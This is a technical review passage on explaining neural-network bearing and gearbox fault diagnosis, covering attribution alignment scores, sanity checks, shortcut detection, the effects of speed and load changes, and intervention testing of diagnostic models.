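Decker and colleagues (2023) used six undamaged Paderborn bearings, six with artificial damage to the outer ring, and five with real outer-ring damage. They trained three networks to separate healthy recordings from artificial damage at 1,500 rpm, using 10,950 signals. The convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters along the signal. The fully connected network (FCN) links every sample in the signal to every unit in its first layer. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the signal in order and carries a memory forward. For comparison, they also used the crude envelope rule described earlier, which checks only BPFO and its multiples.

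The tests used real damage, both at the same speed and at 900 rpm. Precision is the proportion of alarms that are right, and recall is the proportion of faults that trigger an alarm.

| Model | Training data: precision / recall | Real damage, 1,500 rpm: precision / recall | Real damage, 900 rpm: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.992 / 0.999 | 0.988 / 0.956 | 0.994 / 0.581 |
| LSTM | 0.995 / 0.993 | 0.991 / 0.814 | 0.996 / 0.524 |
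| FCN | 0.980 / 0.996 | 0.958 / 0.639 | 0.487 / 0.462 |
| Envelope rule | 0.949 / 0.815 | 0.701 / 0.751 | 0.657 / 0.844 |

All three networks looked equally good on the training data. The CNN still found nearly every fault on real damage, while the FCN missed more than a third. Changing the speed to 900 rpm then cut the CNN's recall from 0.956 to 0.581, while its precision stayed at 0.994. About 1,380 of the 3,070 signals at that speed were faulty, so the CNN missed almost 580 faults but raised only about five false alarms. The FCN's alarms were right 49% of the time in a test set where 45% of the signals were faulty, which is little better than raising alarms at random.

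The high precision may be partly due to leakage, since Decker and colleagues do not report keeping any of the six healthy bearings out of training.

The team then measured alignment on 200 signals that each network had classified as faulty, once from the training data and once from the recordings at 900 rpm. They used four attribution methods: Integrated Gradients, Shapley values, GradSHAP (which averages gradients over random baselines) and LIME. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Accurate Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Maged, Haridy and Shen, 2024) explains that LIME perturbs the input many times, fits a simple model to the network's outputs and uses that model's coefficients as scores.

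On faults that the envelope rule could also detect, the CNN had the highest alignment, followed by the LSTM and then the FCN. They ranked in the same order on real damage. At 900 rpm, the CNN and LSTM were again better aligned than the FCN. For one real fault, the CNN's scores concentrated on the spike at BPFO, while the FCN missed the fault and its scores fell on several unrelated peaks. All three networks had much lower alignment on faults that the envelope rule missed, so they evidently used some other characteristic to detect those.

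Decker and colleagues conclude that alignment helped them predict which network would generalise. This approach is attractive because it needs no data from the new condition, but they compared only three networks, so the rankings by alignment and performance would match one time in six even if the two were unrelated. The published error bars show variation between signals, not whether the ranking would stay the same after retraining. High alignment also did not guarantee good generalisation, since even the best-aligned network lost over a third of its recall at the new speed.

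The team also gave the envelope rule an advantage by choosing its threshold separately for each dataset, including both test sets, to maximise the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall). At 900 rpm the rule's F1 score is 0.739, against 0.733 for the CNN, but an engineer on site would not have the correct labels needed to tune the threshold this way. The same rule decided which faults counted as detectable, so the alignment results also depend on the tuning.

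The alignment scores may also depend on the signals, not only on the networks. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline, so a tall peak gets a higher score than a low one even if the network is equally sensitive to both. Detectable faults have tall BPFO peaks by definition, which alone could explain some of their higher alignment. Signal differences may also affect the comparison at 900 rpm, where about half of the FCN's alarms were false. Many of the signals behind the FCN's low alignment therefore probably came from healthy bearings, which have no crack to produce a BPFO peak.

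### Adding the frequency of the ringing

The structure around a cracked bearing rings at the carrier frequency, while the impacts that set it ringing repeat at the modulation frequency. The domain mapping scores only the second. Chen and colleagues extended the approach in 2025 with a method called CS-SHAP, which scores combinations of the two. They first compute a short-time Fourier transform (STFT), which gives the signal's frequency content in successive short windows. They then square its magnitude and take a second Fourier transform along the time axis:

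$$\text{CS}(f,\alpha) = \mathcal F_{t\to\alpha}\big[\,|\text{STFT}(f,t)|^2\,\big]$$

The result is a map with the carrier frequency f on one axis and the modulation frequency α on the other. The imitation crack described above would appear at f = 3,000 Hz and α = 76.4 Hz. As in the earlier method, the phase serves as a remainder, the inverse transformation goes in front of the trained network, and SHAP scores the points on the map.

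Chen and colleagues first tested CS-SHAP on simulated signals with three classes: healthy and two faults. All three classes contained a series of pulses ringing at 1,500 Hz and repeating 50 times a second, which therefore could not help tell them apart. Each fault also had its own series of pulses. CS-SHAP assigned no importance to the shared pulses and attributed each fault's pulses to the correct class. It also showed that the network recognised healthy signals largely because the pulses of both faults were missing.

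On the CWRU bearings, the outer-ring fault had two components with the same modulation frequency, BPFO, but different carriers, at 2,870 and 3,400 Hz. Scores over the envelope spectrum showed that BPFO mattered but could not separate the two components. CS-SHAP assigned a larger contribution to the one at 3,400 Hz. Scores over the ordinary spectrum did not clearly separate an inner-ring fault from a ball fault, because the two rang at similar frequencies and the method assigned both positive and negative contributions to the same region.

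Chen and colleagues found that the network recognised healthy recordings partly by a steady tone at 360 Hz, twelve times the shaft frequency. The CWRU dataset has only one pair of healthy bearings, so this tone may come from the way the rig was assembled for that recording. The network's 100% accuracy doesn't rule this out, because the team chose test segments at random. They also had to identify each class's characteristic components from the recordings. Agreement between the scores and that list therefore shows that the network used components that distinguish these recordings, whether or not the fault produced them.

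### Comparing attributions with a known answer

On real machines, nobody knows in advance what a correct heat map should look like, so Mey and Neufeld built a synthetic dataset in which the two classes differed in only one property. Every signal contained two tones of constant frequency and a sine wave of rising frequency, like the vibration of a motor speeding up. In one class, they clipped the tops and bottoms of the rising wave, which adds lines to the spectrum at multiples of its frequency. A good explanation should highlight those lines and ignore the constant tones.

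Their convolutional networks classified these signals perfectly, but none of the three attribution methods they tested met all their criteria. Grad-CAM ignored the constant tones and highlighted the extra lines in the clipped signals, but in the normal signals it also highlighted regions with no class-specific information. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the inputs, highlighted the constant tones too. A version of LIME adapted to whole datasets found the right regions, but only as broad bands, and it could not explain individual signals.

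A known answer of this kind describes the data, not the network. An odd heat map may therefore be a faithful explanation of a network that uses odd evidence, and perfect accuracy does not fully rule this out. But two explanation methods can be compared directly on the same prediction of the same network. On real data from an unbalanced motor, with the frequency spectrum as input, Grad-CAM and LRP disagreed. Grad-CAM highlighted lines that moved with the motor's speed, as expected for an imbalance, while LRP mostly highlighted resonances at fixed frequencies. An engineer who saw only the Grad-CAM map would have trusted the network more than one who saw only the LRP map.

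Some disagreements between explanation methods are harmless because the methods measure different things. Maged and colleagues used one simulated dataset and got different rankings of sensor features from LIME and from a random forest's built-in importance measure. The forest's measure describes which features help across all the data, whereas LIME describes a single prediction, and a feature can matter for one machine without mattering on average. This difference cannot explain the disagreement between Grad-CAM and LRP, since both were explaining individual predictions.

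### Occlusion and randomisation

An occlusion test checks faithfulness by removing the highest-scoring parts of the input and measuring how much the output changes. Hsu, Frusque and colleagues used this test in *Explainable AI Guided Unsupervised Fault Diagnostics for High-Voltage Circuit Breakers* (2025). They altered the tension of a breaker's spring by 10% in either direction or thinned the oil in its damper, then recorded the breaker opening with three vibration sensors and a microphone. A clustering algorithm sorted the recordings into five groups without using fault labels. They then trained a small classifier to reproduce the groups and explained its outputs with Integrated Gradients, using the average healthy spectrogram as the baseline.

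For the test, Hsu and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the values in each spectrogram with zeros, starting with the highest-scoring ones. If x̃ is the altered spectrogram and ŷ the group originally predicted, the effect is

$$\Delta = |C(x)_{\hat y} - C(\tilde x)_{\hat y}|$$

where C gives the classifier's confidence in that group. They repeated the procedure with randomly chosen values. Confidence changed considerably more when the attributions guided the removal, so the scores did identify values that the classifier depended on.

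Removing the loudest parts of a signal would be a more demanding comparison than random removal. Attribution scores often favour loud parts, so removing them without consulting any explanation might do nearly as much damage. Zeros can also create a spectrogram unlike anything in the classifier's training data, and its confidence may change because of the zeros themselves. Even a convincing result can confirm only that certain values drove the classifier's assignment to a group, not that a weak spring caused those values.

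Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a different check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and recomputed the heat maps. A map that looks the same afterwards cannot explain what the network learned. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method that produces crisp images, hardly changed when the upper layers were randomised. Integrated Gradients gave mixed results, because multiplying by the input left the outline of the pictured object visible even in maps of randomised networks.

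In an envelope spectrum, a tall peak at BPFO is the equivalent of the object's outline, so a network with random weights might get fairly high alignment scores on faults with such peaks. Computing the IAS for a randomised copy of each network would show how much of the score comes from training. Decker and colleagues do not report this control.

### Cues that nobody suspects

Passing these checks does not ensure that people will notice a shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted artificial cues in image datasets, trained networks that verifiably relied on them, and tested whether explanations would reveal the cue to someone who didn't know what to look for. The explanation methods they tried, including attribution, were ineffective, especially when the cue was hard to see, such as a slight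 blur of the background. Attribution maps also sometimes pointed to a cue the network did not rely on.

Vibration data can contain many cues like blur. For example, a sensor with a slightly different sensitivity or noise level changes the whole spectrum a little without adding a peak. Its influence would be spread thinly over a heat map, and an engineer looking for BPFO would have no particular reason to suspect it.

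Lapuschkin and colleagues, who found the source tags on the horse pictures, used a tool called Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) for this purpose. It computes heat maps for a whole dataset and groups similar ones, so that a person can inspect a few strategies instead of thousands of predictions. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested SpRAy under conditions closer to those in industry, with few examples and very strong shortcuts. In most of its image datasets, a cue matched the label in up to 98% of a class's images, and each rare combination of cue and label had only eight training images. One network reached 97.5% accuracy on validation data that contained the same shortcut, but only 51.1% on test data without it, about the same as guessing.

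SpRAy separated the groups almost perfectly when the cue was the brightness of the background. It did much worse when the cue was a watermark of varying opacity on photographs of faces, where only 20% of the images it assigned to one rare group belonged there. When the cue was a person's gender in a task about hair colour, Delzer and Bender obtained no usable groups. Although they knew the planted cue in every case, they still needed extensive tuning and usually had to sort the clusters by hand. They doubt that someone who didn't know the cue could have done this.

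SpRAy revealed some cues that nobody had planted. In a set of tissue images from two hospitals, it grouped the images by a black bar that covered part of a few of them, instead of by the difference in colour between the hospitals. The bar happened to occur in only one class. So the method can reveal an unsuspected cue, but a conspicuous cue may hide another that affects far more of the data.

Mistakes at this stage carry over into attempts to repair the network. One repair method in the study penalises a network for reacting to a known cue. The researchers tested it on microscope images of ovarian follicles, where follicle size was a natural shortcut to the stage of development. When they supplied the true groups, the method raised average accuracy across groups from 72.5% to 79.8%. With groups from SpRAy, the method lowered it to 68.8%.

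The most consistent method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, needs no such groups and had the best average accuracy in six of nine tests. It alters images until the network changes its answer, and a teacher then checks whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. Delzer and Bender used a network trained on balanced data as the teacher instead of a human expert. Most people can tell whether an altered photograph still shows a smile, but a teacher for bearing faults would have to judge from an altered waveform whether the ring is still cracked.

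## Why is the check harder when operating conditions change?

An alignment score compares an attribution map with the frequencies at which a fault should appear. A change in speed or load can disturb this comparison by moving the fault's signature, altering how strongly the machine transmits that signature to the sensor, leading the network to respond to different evidence, or giving the attribution method inputs unlike the training data. Decker and colleagues measured low alignment scores overall at 900 rpm, and any of these effects could have contributed.

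### Several causes, one low score

The formula for BPFO, the outer-ring fault frequency, gives the frequency of the fault signature but not its strength. According to *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2026), vibration tends to be more intense at high speed and load, while low load can weaken or mask some fault features. The housing also responds more strongly at some frequencies than others, so resonance may amplify a vibration component at one speed but not another.

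A fault can change the operating condition. *Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems Under Unknown Operating Conditions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fault may disturb how a machine transmits motion, so that it no longer runs at the speed or load the operator set. In the causal graph, this adds an arrow from the fault Y to the condition C. Information about the condition in a network's features may then also be evidence of the fault, and removing it could harm the diagnosis.

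A network can rely on different evidence at different machine speeds, even though its weights stay the same, because its sensitivity to one part of the input can depend on the rest. In the earlier example of a detector with the score 2p + ph², the second peak h had no effect when the first peak p was missing.

An invented example shows why the alignment score cannot separate these causes. Suppose that, near a given recording, a network's output behaves like a weighted sum of spectral values, and that each value's attribution is its weight times its height above the baseline. At 1,500 rpm the BPFO peak has a height of 6, a weight of 1 and a baseline of 0, and the attributions elsewhere add up to 12. The informative attribution share (IAS), the part of the total that lies at fault frequencies, is 6/18, or 33%. At 900 rpm it is 2/14, or 14%. Each of these changes alone would produce that drop:

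- The impacts are weaker, or the housing transmits them less well, so the peak has a height of only 2.
- The peak still has a height of 6, but the network is only a third as sensitive to it.
- The peak and the sensitivity are unchanged, but the engineer has chosen a baseline recording with a peak of height 4 at that frequency.

The IAS would fall if the sensitivity changed, but also if the peak moved outside the band where the engineer looks for it. Only the change in sensitivity would mean that the network relied less on the fault evidence.

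### Combining the score with the prediction

Knowing whether the prediction was right narrows the possibilities a little.

| Prediction | Alignment | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | High | The textbook evidence probably contributed | A peak so tall that even an untrained network would get a high score |
| Right | Low | The score does not confirm that the network used the textbook evidence | Other real symptoms, a shortcut, misplaced bands or an unreliable attribution |
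| Wrong | High | The network may have responded to the right frequencies but drawn the wrong conclusion | Another fault with a peak at the same frequency, or a tall peak as above |
| Wrong | Low | The network may have missed the fault evidence or relied on something else | A signature too weak to detect, misplaced bands or an unreliable attribution |

A correct prediction with low alignment may still be sound. On the Paderborn faults without clear BPFO peaks, the networks may have used broadband vibration from worn raceways, which is a real symptom, or some peculiarity of the bearings.

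If a network misses a fault despite high alignment, the first thing to examine is how it turns evidence into a label. It may have learned at 1,500 rpm how tall a BPFO peak should be, and a weaker peak at 900 rpm may be below that height. The network may even have counted the peak as evidence against a fault, and alignment could still be high because the IAS ignores the sign of an attribution.

Decker and colleagues scored only signals that the networks had classified as faulty. The alignment scores at 900 rpm therefore exclude recordings of faults the networks missed, which could have helped explain why the networks failed.

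### Bands in hertz

Suppose an engineer takes the frequency bands that worked at 1,500 rpm and uses them at 900 rpm. The band for BPFO runs from 74.8 to 77.9 Hz, but BPFO is now at 45.8 Hz. The old bands catch only two of the first eleven lines, the fifth and tenth multiples of BPFO. Because the speeds are in the ratio three to five, these fall exactly where the third and sixth multiples did at 1,500 rpm.

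A change of load can have the same effect. In a bearing experiment in *From Noise to Prognosis* (2026), the shaft turned at 1,797 rpm without load and at 1,730 rpm under a load of three horsepower. The outer-ring fault frequency, which was 3.585 times the shaft frequency, fell from 107.4 to 103.4 Hz. This 3.7% drop is enough to move the line out of a band that extends 2% to either side of the no-load frequency.

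Recomputing BPFO for each speed puts the bands back in the right places, but it also changes their width. Each band spans 4% of its centre frequency, so for BPFO and the ten harmonics that Decker and colleagues used, the total width is

$$0.04 \times \text{BPFO} \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 11) = 2.64 \times \text{BPFO}$$

The following calculation does not appear in any of the cited papers. It combines these settings with the Paderborn bearing geometry and assumes a spectrum that extends to 32,000 Hz with one value every 4 Hz. The last two rows give the scores of a network whose attribution is spread evenly over the whole spectrum. The informative signal-to-noise ratio (ISNR) is the alignment measure that squares the attributions.

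| | 1,500 rpm | 900 rpm |
|---|---|---|
| BPFO | 76.4 Hz | 45.8 Hz |
| Total width of the bands | 202 Hz | 121 Hz |
| Spectral values inside the bands | 50 | 30 |
| IAS with even attribution | 0.62% | 0.37% |
| ISNR with even attribution | −22.0 dB | −24.2 dB |

If attribution were spread evenly, the score would fall by 40% just because the machine slowed from 1,500 to 900 rpm. A network whose IAS fell from 5% to 3% over the same change would score about eight times the even-spread score at both speeds, so the drop would not indicate weaker alignment. Dividing by the even-spread score is only a rough correction, because real attributions are rarely even. If most of a network's attribution lay below 1,000 Hz, the right comparison would be with an even spread over that range.

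### Multiples of shaft speed

Engineers can avoid both problems by measuring frequency in orders, which are multiples of the shaft frequency. The outer-ring line of the Paderborn bearing lies at 3.054 orders at any constant speed. If the spectrum also ends at the same order for every speed, each band covers the same share of the spectrum at every speed. For the Paderborn recordings, a limit of 1,280 orders corresponds to 32,000 Hz at 1,500 rpm and 19,200 Hz at 900 rpm.

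Wheat, Habibi and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Domain Shifts in Electric Motor Vibration Data for Unseen Operating Conditions*, obtain such a spectrum by changing the number of samples N in each window:

$$N = \text{round}\left(\frac{f_s\, d}{f_o}\right)$$

Here f_s is the sampling frequency, f_o the shaft frequency and d the number of shaft turns in the window. With d = 4 and 64,000 samples per second, the window is 10,240 samples long at 1,500 rpm and 17,067 at 900 rpm. Each window covers about four turns, so neighbouring spectral values are always a quarter of an order apart.

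An engineer can relabel the axis of an existing attribution map in orders without changing the network. The engineer can instead train a new network on order spectra, which may help it diagnose faults at new speeds.

Both uses require the shaft speed. A 3% error in the speed moves every line by 3% on the order axis, far enough to leave a 2% band. Estimating the speed from the vibration is difficult when the recording is short. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) describes a network that predicts a fault's characteristic frequency, so that an engineer can compare it with the theoretical value. When the network was trained on mixed speeds in the JNU dataset, its median error for inner-ring faults was 8.63 Hz. The paper attributes this error to the difficulty of inferring both the fault signature and the speed from one short segment.

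Converting frequencies to orders aligns the impact rate across speeds, because that rate follows the shaft speed. The ringing stays roughly fixed in hertz, so its order changes with shaft speed even when the speed is measured perfectly. For example, a resonance at 3,000 Hz lies at 120 orders when the shaft turns at 1,500 rpm and at 200 orders when it turns at 900 rpm. If a network relies on the ringing, its attributions will seem to shift on the order axis even though it uses the same evidence.

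Slip and load also move the fault line slightly. A load along the shaft can increase the contact angle θ between the balls and the rings. By the BPFO formula, increasing θ from 0° to 15° in the Paderborn bearing would raise the frequency of the outer-ring line by about 1.1%, which is half of the tolerance, even without slip.

Wheat and colleagues also had to correct for the change in vibration energy. For each component H of the order spectrum, measured in decibels, they fitted a quadratic function of the speed f_o and the load T to recordings of healthy bearings. They then subtracted everything except the constant:

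$$\hat H = H - \left(a_1 f_o + a_2 T + a_3 f_o^2 + a_4 f_o T + a_5 T^2\right)$$

The method applies the correction to every new bearing as if it were healthy, because the bearing's state is unknown, although faulty bearings were expected to follow a different curve. It also assumes steady running, no nearby resonance, and speeds and loads within the training range.

The test used an electric motor with three healthy and three faulty bearings. The training data never included the bearing being tested or the three test conditions, which were 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 rpm with a load of 5 newton-metres. A simple classifier that compared each recording with its nearest neighbours separated healthy from faulty recordings with 94% accuracy when it used the corrected order spectrum of the envelope. Its accuracy was 58% with ordinary frequency spectra and 34% with ordinary envelope spectra. Each bearing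 had equal weight, so giving the same answer every time would have scored 50%.

The 94% comes from perfect results on 17 of the 18 combinations of bearing and speed and complete failure on the other, a healthy bearing at 3,000 rpm. The classifier labelled every recording from that combination as faulty, so it was responding to something about the condition or the bearing other than damage. The correction had not made these recordings resemble the training data. A second classifier, built to distinguish them from healthy training recordings, misclassified only 6% of them.

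Sensor position also mattered. The method reached 89% using only the sensor on the motor's chassis, but 63% using only the one under the test bench. The bearings, speeds and processing were the same, so the difference must come from how the vibration reached each sensor, which dividing by shaft speed cannot correct.

### A gearbox under changing speed and load

Han, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of speed and load on a gearbox in *Rethinking the Role of Operating Conditions for Learning-based Multi-condition Fault Diagnosis*. In one experiment, the speed went from 2,000 to 1,500 rpm and back at a constant load. In the other, the load went from 20 to 15 newton-metres and back at 1,000 rpm. Speed and load each changed by a quarter, and a fault appeared partway through each run.

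Han and colleagues used a convolutional encoder to turn short stretches of six vibration signals into 64 features. A classifier then mapped the features to a healthy state or one of three faults. They trained the encoder and classifier together with a method intended to make the features work across operating conditions. At each step, the method updates the network on some conditions and measures how well the update works on others. They then kept the encoder fixed and trained a new, shallow classifier on its features.

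| Condition that changed | Encoder and classifier trained together | Same encoder, new classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, with broken teeth | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Load | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both classifiers received the same features, so the 0.80 did not arise simply because the encoder failed to extract fault evidence. Han and colleagues suggest that the original classifier had learned combinations of features tied to particular speeds. An attribution map could easily hide this kind of failure, because the relevant part of the signal might influence the output and still lead to the wrong label.

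The test was less demanding than one on a new speed, because both steady conditions were in the training data and only the transitions between them were new. Han and colleagues also do not report using different gears for training and testing, so the perfect scores under changing load may partly come from recognizing a particular damaged gear. The load experiment ran at a lower speed than the speed experiment, so their results are harder to compare.

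Han and colleagues inspected the features with t-SNE, a method that plots points with many dimensions on a flat map and tries to keep close neighbours together. On the training data, the features separated by fault, as intended, but also by operating condition. They take this as a sign of effective feature extraction. It also means that features described as condition-invariant still carried information about the condition, which a classifier could use. The map does not show whether either classifier used that information.

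### Do the attributions themselves stay stable?

Recent studies have measured how attributions change when the data shift, though mostly outside machine diagnosis. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, trained models on tables of data, then added noise to the test data or rescaled its values. They used a version of SHAP to rank the features before and after each change and measured performance with the AUROC. Three of their results with random forests show how loosely the two are connected:

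| Test data | AUROC before and after | Change in the most important features |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, with noise | 94.7% to 84.6% | Top five and their order unchanged |
| Consumer spending, rescaled | 87.0% to 86.6% | Same top ten, but only two kept their rank |
| Communities and crime, rescaled | 90.2% to 81.1% | Only one of the top three remained |

Zafar and colleagues warn that stable attributions can be misleading when performance collapses. The attributions described a model that had not changed, so their stability was not an error in the attribution method. A model may keep relying on a feature after it no longer indicates the fault. For instance, a bearing network might still use energy near 76 Hz when the speed drops from 1,500 to 900 rpm, and a faithful attribution map would look much the same at both speeds.

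A model's attributions can change even when it keeps applying the same correct rule. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives an example in which a model learns to add two inputs. In training, the first input lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2, and in use the ranges are swapped. The distribution of predictions stays the same. But if each attribution is the input minus its training average, the average attribution of the first input rises from 0 to 1 and that of the second falls from 0 to −1.

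In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) tried to measure faithfulness directly. He trained a detector of fraudulent card transactions on early data, left it unchanged and explained its output in four later periods. To test each explanation, he replaced the five most important features with their training medians and recorded the relative change in the detector's score. The average change fell 9.1%, from 0.0349 in the first period to 0.0317 in the last. Feature rankings remained similar from one period to the next, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.83. He found no statistical evidence that the relation between the features and fraud had changed.

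Ozechi concludes that the explanations became less faithful, but the drop could also mean that the detector's evidence had spread over more features. The five most important features held 18% of the total attribution in the first period and 17% in the last, so replacing them should have had a smaller effect even if every explanation was perfectly faithful. As with an alignment score, the signal, the detector's use of evidence and the quality of the explanation can all affect the result.

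He also tested old explanations on detectors retrained with newer data. Replacing the features ranked highest in the old explanations had 72% to 77% of the effect of replacing those selected using new explanations. An engineer who updates a diagnostic network after a change of speed therefore needs to generate new explanations, even if the old ones still look sensible.

A model's explanations can vary even when operating conditions stay the same. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports repeated SHAP runs on the same model and inputs. On one credit dataset, two runs disagreed about the most important feature in 42.9% of comparisons when the method drew its background data at random. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports results for 50 models trained on the same data with different random seeds. The order of importance was unstable for 23% of feature pairs when the test set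 was fixed, and for 37% when the data split also varied. A difference in explanations between 1,500 and 900 rpm therefore means little unless it exceeds the differences found at a single speed between repeated runs, retrained networks and samples of recordings.

Choosing a baseline is harder after the speed changes. If the baseline is a healthy recording at 1,500 rpm and the test recording comes from a cracked bearing at 900 rpm, the attribution reflects both the change in speed and the crack. A healthy recording at 900 rpm would separate the two effects better, but the engineer may not have one, and even with one, the network's output for it may be wrong.

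Explanation methods that fit a simpler model to the original may also be unreliable because the fit may hold only for familiar data. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear model trained to imitate a neural network predicted house prices worse than the network within the training range, but better in the areas with the highest incomes. Judging the network by the linear model would have overestimated the network's accuracy in those areas.

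Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, study a related failure, mostly in explainers for language models. These explainers describe a network's internal activity as a combination of patterns learned from familiar inputs. On unfamiliar inputs, the activity varies in directions that these patterns capture less well, even though the network has not changed. The researchers prove that the extra error is zero only if the directions of the new activity match those the patterns capture, and that it lies between two multiples of the squared distance between the two sets of directions. An explainer fitted to a bearing network at 1,500 rpm could lose accuracy at 900 rpm in the same way.

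Occlusion tests, which remove part of the input and measure the effect, have the same difficulty. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. The scores must predict the effect of changing the input, and the changed inputs must be of a kind the model was trained on. If a network was trained only at 1,500 rpm, even an unaltered recording at 900 rpm is outside its training data, so an occlusion test at that speed compares the network's outputs for two signals of a kind it was not trained on.

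## Can changing the signal on purpose settle what a model relies on?

An occlusion test removes the parts of a signal that an attribution method scored highest. In an intervention test, the tester instead changes one factor in the machine, such as the fault or the speed, holds everything else fixed and observes the diagnosis. The tester can alter the machine itself, for example by fitting a cracked bearing, or imitate the effect by editing a recording.

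Such a test reveals more than an attribution because it needs no baseline and no rule for dividing credit. In the earlier example of a detector with the fault score 2p + ph², Shapley values assigned 4 points to the BPFO peak and 2 to the peak at twice that frequency. Deleting the BPFO peak lowers the score from 6 to 0, while deleting the other lowers it only to 2. The detector therefore cannot report this fault without the BPFO peak, a fact that cannot be inferred from the Shapley values.

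Attributions are still useful for choosing what to change in the signal. Chen and colleagues used them to find that a network recognised healthy CWRU recordings partly by a steady tone at 360 Hz. Adding that tone to a recording of a cracked bearing would show whether the tone can change the diagnosis to "healthy".

### Invariance and sensitivity

Let x(y, c, m, u) be the signal that machine m produces with fault y under operating condition c, where u stands for noise and anything else that varies between recordings. If f(x) is the model's diagnosis, it should meet two requirements:

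$$\text{Invariance:}\quad f\big(x(y,c,m,u)\big) = f\big(x(y,c',m,u)\big)$$

$$\text{Sensitivity:}\quad f\big(x(y,c,m,u)\big) \neq f\big(x(y',c,m,u)\big)\quad\text{for } y'\neq y$$

The diagnosis should change when only the fault changes, but not when only the operating condition does. A model that always outputs "healthy" gives the same diagnosis under every condition, so this consistency means little unless the model also responds to faults. Both requirements apply only where the fault leaves a detectable trace. If a low load hides a crack completely, no model could still diagnose it.

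Nobody can repeat a run with exactly the same noise, so testers compare how often each diagnosis occurs. They also have to set the fault themselves. Hard use damages bearings, so cracks may be more common at high load in ordinary recordings, and comparing cracked with healthy bearings would then also compare different loads. In causal notation, do(Y = y) means that someone has set the fault Y to y. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) explains that this operation removes every arrow into the fault in the causal graph, including the one from the environment. A fault can also slow the machine down, so testers must set the speed and load as well.

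Brito, Susto and colleagues (2022), in *Fault Diagnosis using eXplainable AI*, describe a test bench that comes close to this. A motor drove a rotor through a belt at about 1,238 rpm, and they ran five tests in each of four states: normal, unbalanced, misaligned and loose. They ran the tests in random order, dismantling the bench and returning it to normal before each one. The random order makes it unlikely that an outside disturbance, such as a pump that runs only in the afternoon, will coincide with one fault. *Physics-Informed Multimodal Bearing Fault Classification under Variable Operating Conditions using Transfer Learning* (2025) notes that the Paderborn rig ran each bearing under several operating conditions, which makes its recordings a natural source for testing invariance.

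Software engineers use the same idea and call it metamorphic testing. A metamorphic relation specifies how a program's outputs for two inputs must relate when the inputs are related in a known way. The tester doesn't need to know the correct output for either input. *A Systematic Mapping Study on Testing of Machine Learning Programs* (2019) found the approach in 11 of 35 testing techniques. *Metamorphic Testing of a Deep Learning based Forecaster* (2019) applied 19 such relations to a forecasting application already in use and found eight issues that ordinary training and validation had missed. The relations also caught 29 of 44 bugs the researchers had planted in a reference version. Invariance is a metamorphic relation, so an engineer can check it on recordings from a working machine even if nobody knows the machine's true state.

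### Four edits to a bearing recording

Edited recordings can test a model with signals that a physical rig cannot produce, such as impacts at a rate that no crack in the Paderborn bearing's outer ring would cause. The four edits below use that bearing at 1,500 rpm, where the ball-pass frequency of the outer ring (BPFO) is 76.4 Hz.

**Add impacts to a healthy recording.** Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts*, simulate a fault signal as a train of impulses i(t), each of which sets off a decaying oscillation h(t):

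$$i(t)=\sum_k a\,\delta\!\left(t-\frac{k}{f_{\text{char}}}+t_0\right),\qquad h(t)=e^{-t/\tau}\cos(2\pi f_{\text{res}}t),\qquad x = h * i$$

Here a is the strength of the impacts, f_char their rate, t₀ a time offset, τ the decay time and f_res the frequency of the ringing. The asterisk stands for convolution, which puts a copy of h at every impulse. They also add random noise, but a real recording already has its own. The tester sets f_char to 76.4 Hz and f_res to, say, 3,000 Hz, and adds x to a healthy recording. Brito and colleagues build training data in a similar way. For faults such as imbalance, they make the amplitudes at the characteristic frequencies differ from those in the healthy recording by at least about 3 decibels, because experts regard a smaller change as insignificant.

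To remove the impacts from a faulty recording, the tester can use the domain mapping of Decker and colleagues to delete BPFO and its multiples from the envelope spectrum and rebuild the waveform. The ringing then continues at a steady level, whereas an undamaged outer ring would not cause it. With the cyclic-spectral transform of Chen and colleagues, the tester can also select the ringing by its frequency. With either method, the tester should recompute the envelope spectrum of the rebuilt waveform, because an altered spectrum does not always correspond exactly to a possible signal.

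**Impacts at a wrong frequency.** The tester repeats the first edit with impacts at 85 Hz, which matches no fault frequency of this bearing. This gives 11% more impacts per second, so the tester makes each one about 5% weaker to keep their total energy the same, leaving rhythm as the only difference between the two edited recordings.

Playing a recording at three fifths of its speed lowers the BPFO line from 76.4 to 45.8 Hz, as slowing the shaft to 900 rpm would. But it also lowers the ringing from 3,000 to 1,800 Hz, while a real housing's resonance would stay the same. *An interpretable deep learning method for bearing fault diagnosis* (2023) uses envelope analysis and resampling to convert signals to multiples of shaft speed, which suits a model that takes the envelope as input. For a network that takes the raw signal, it is better to start with a healthy recording made at 900 rpm and add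 impacts that repeat at 45.8 Hz and ring at 3,000 Hz.

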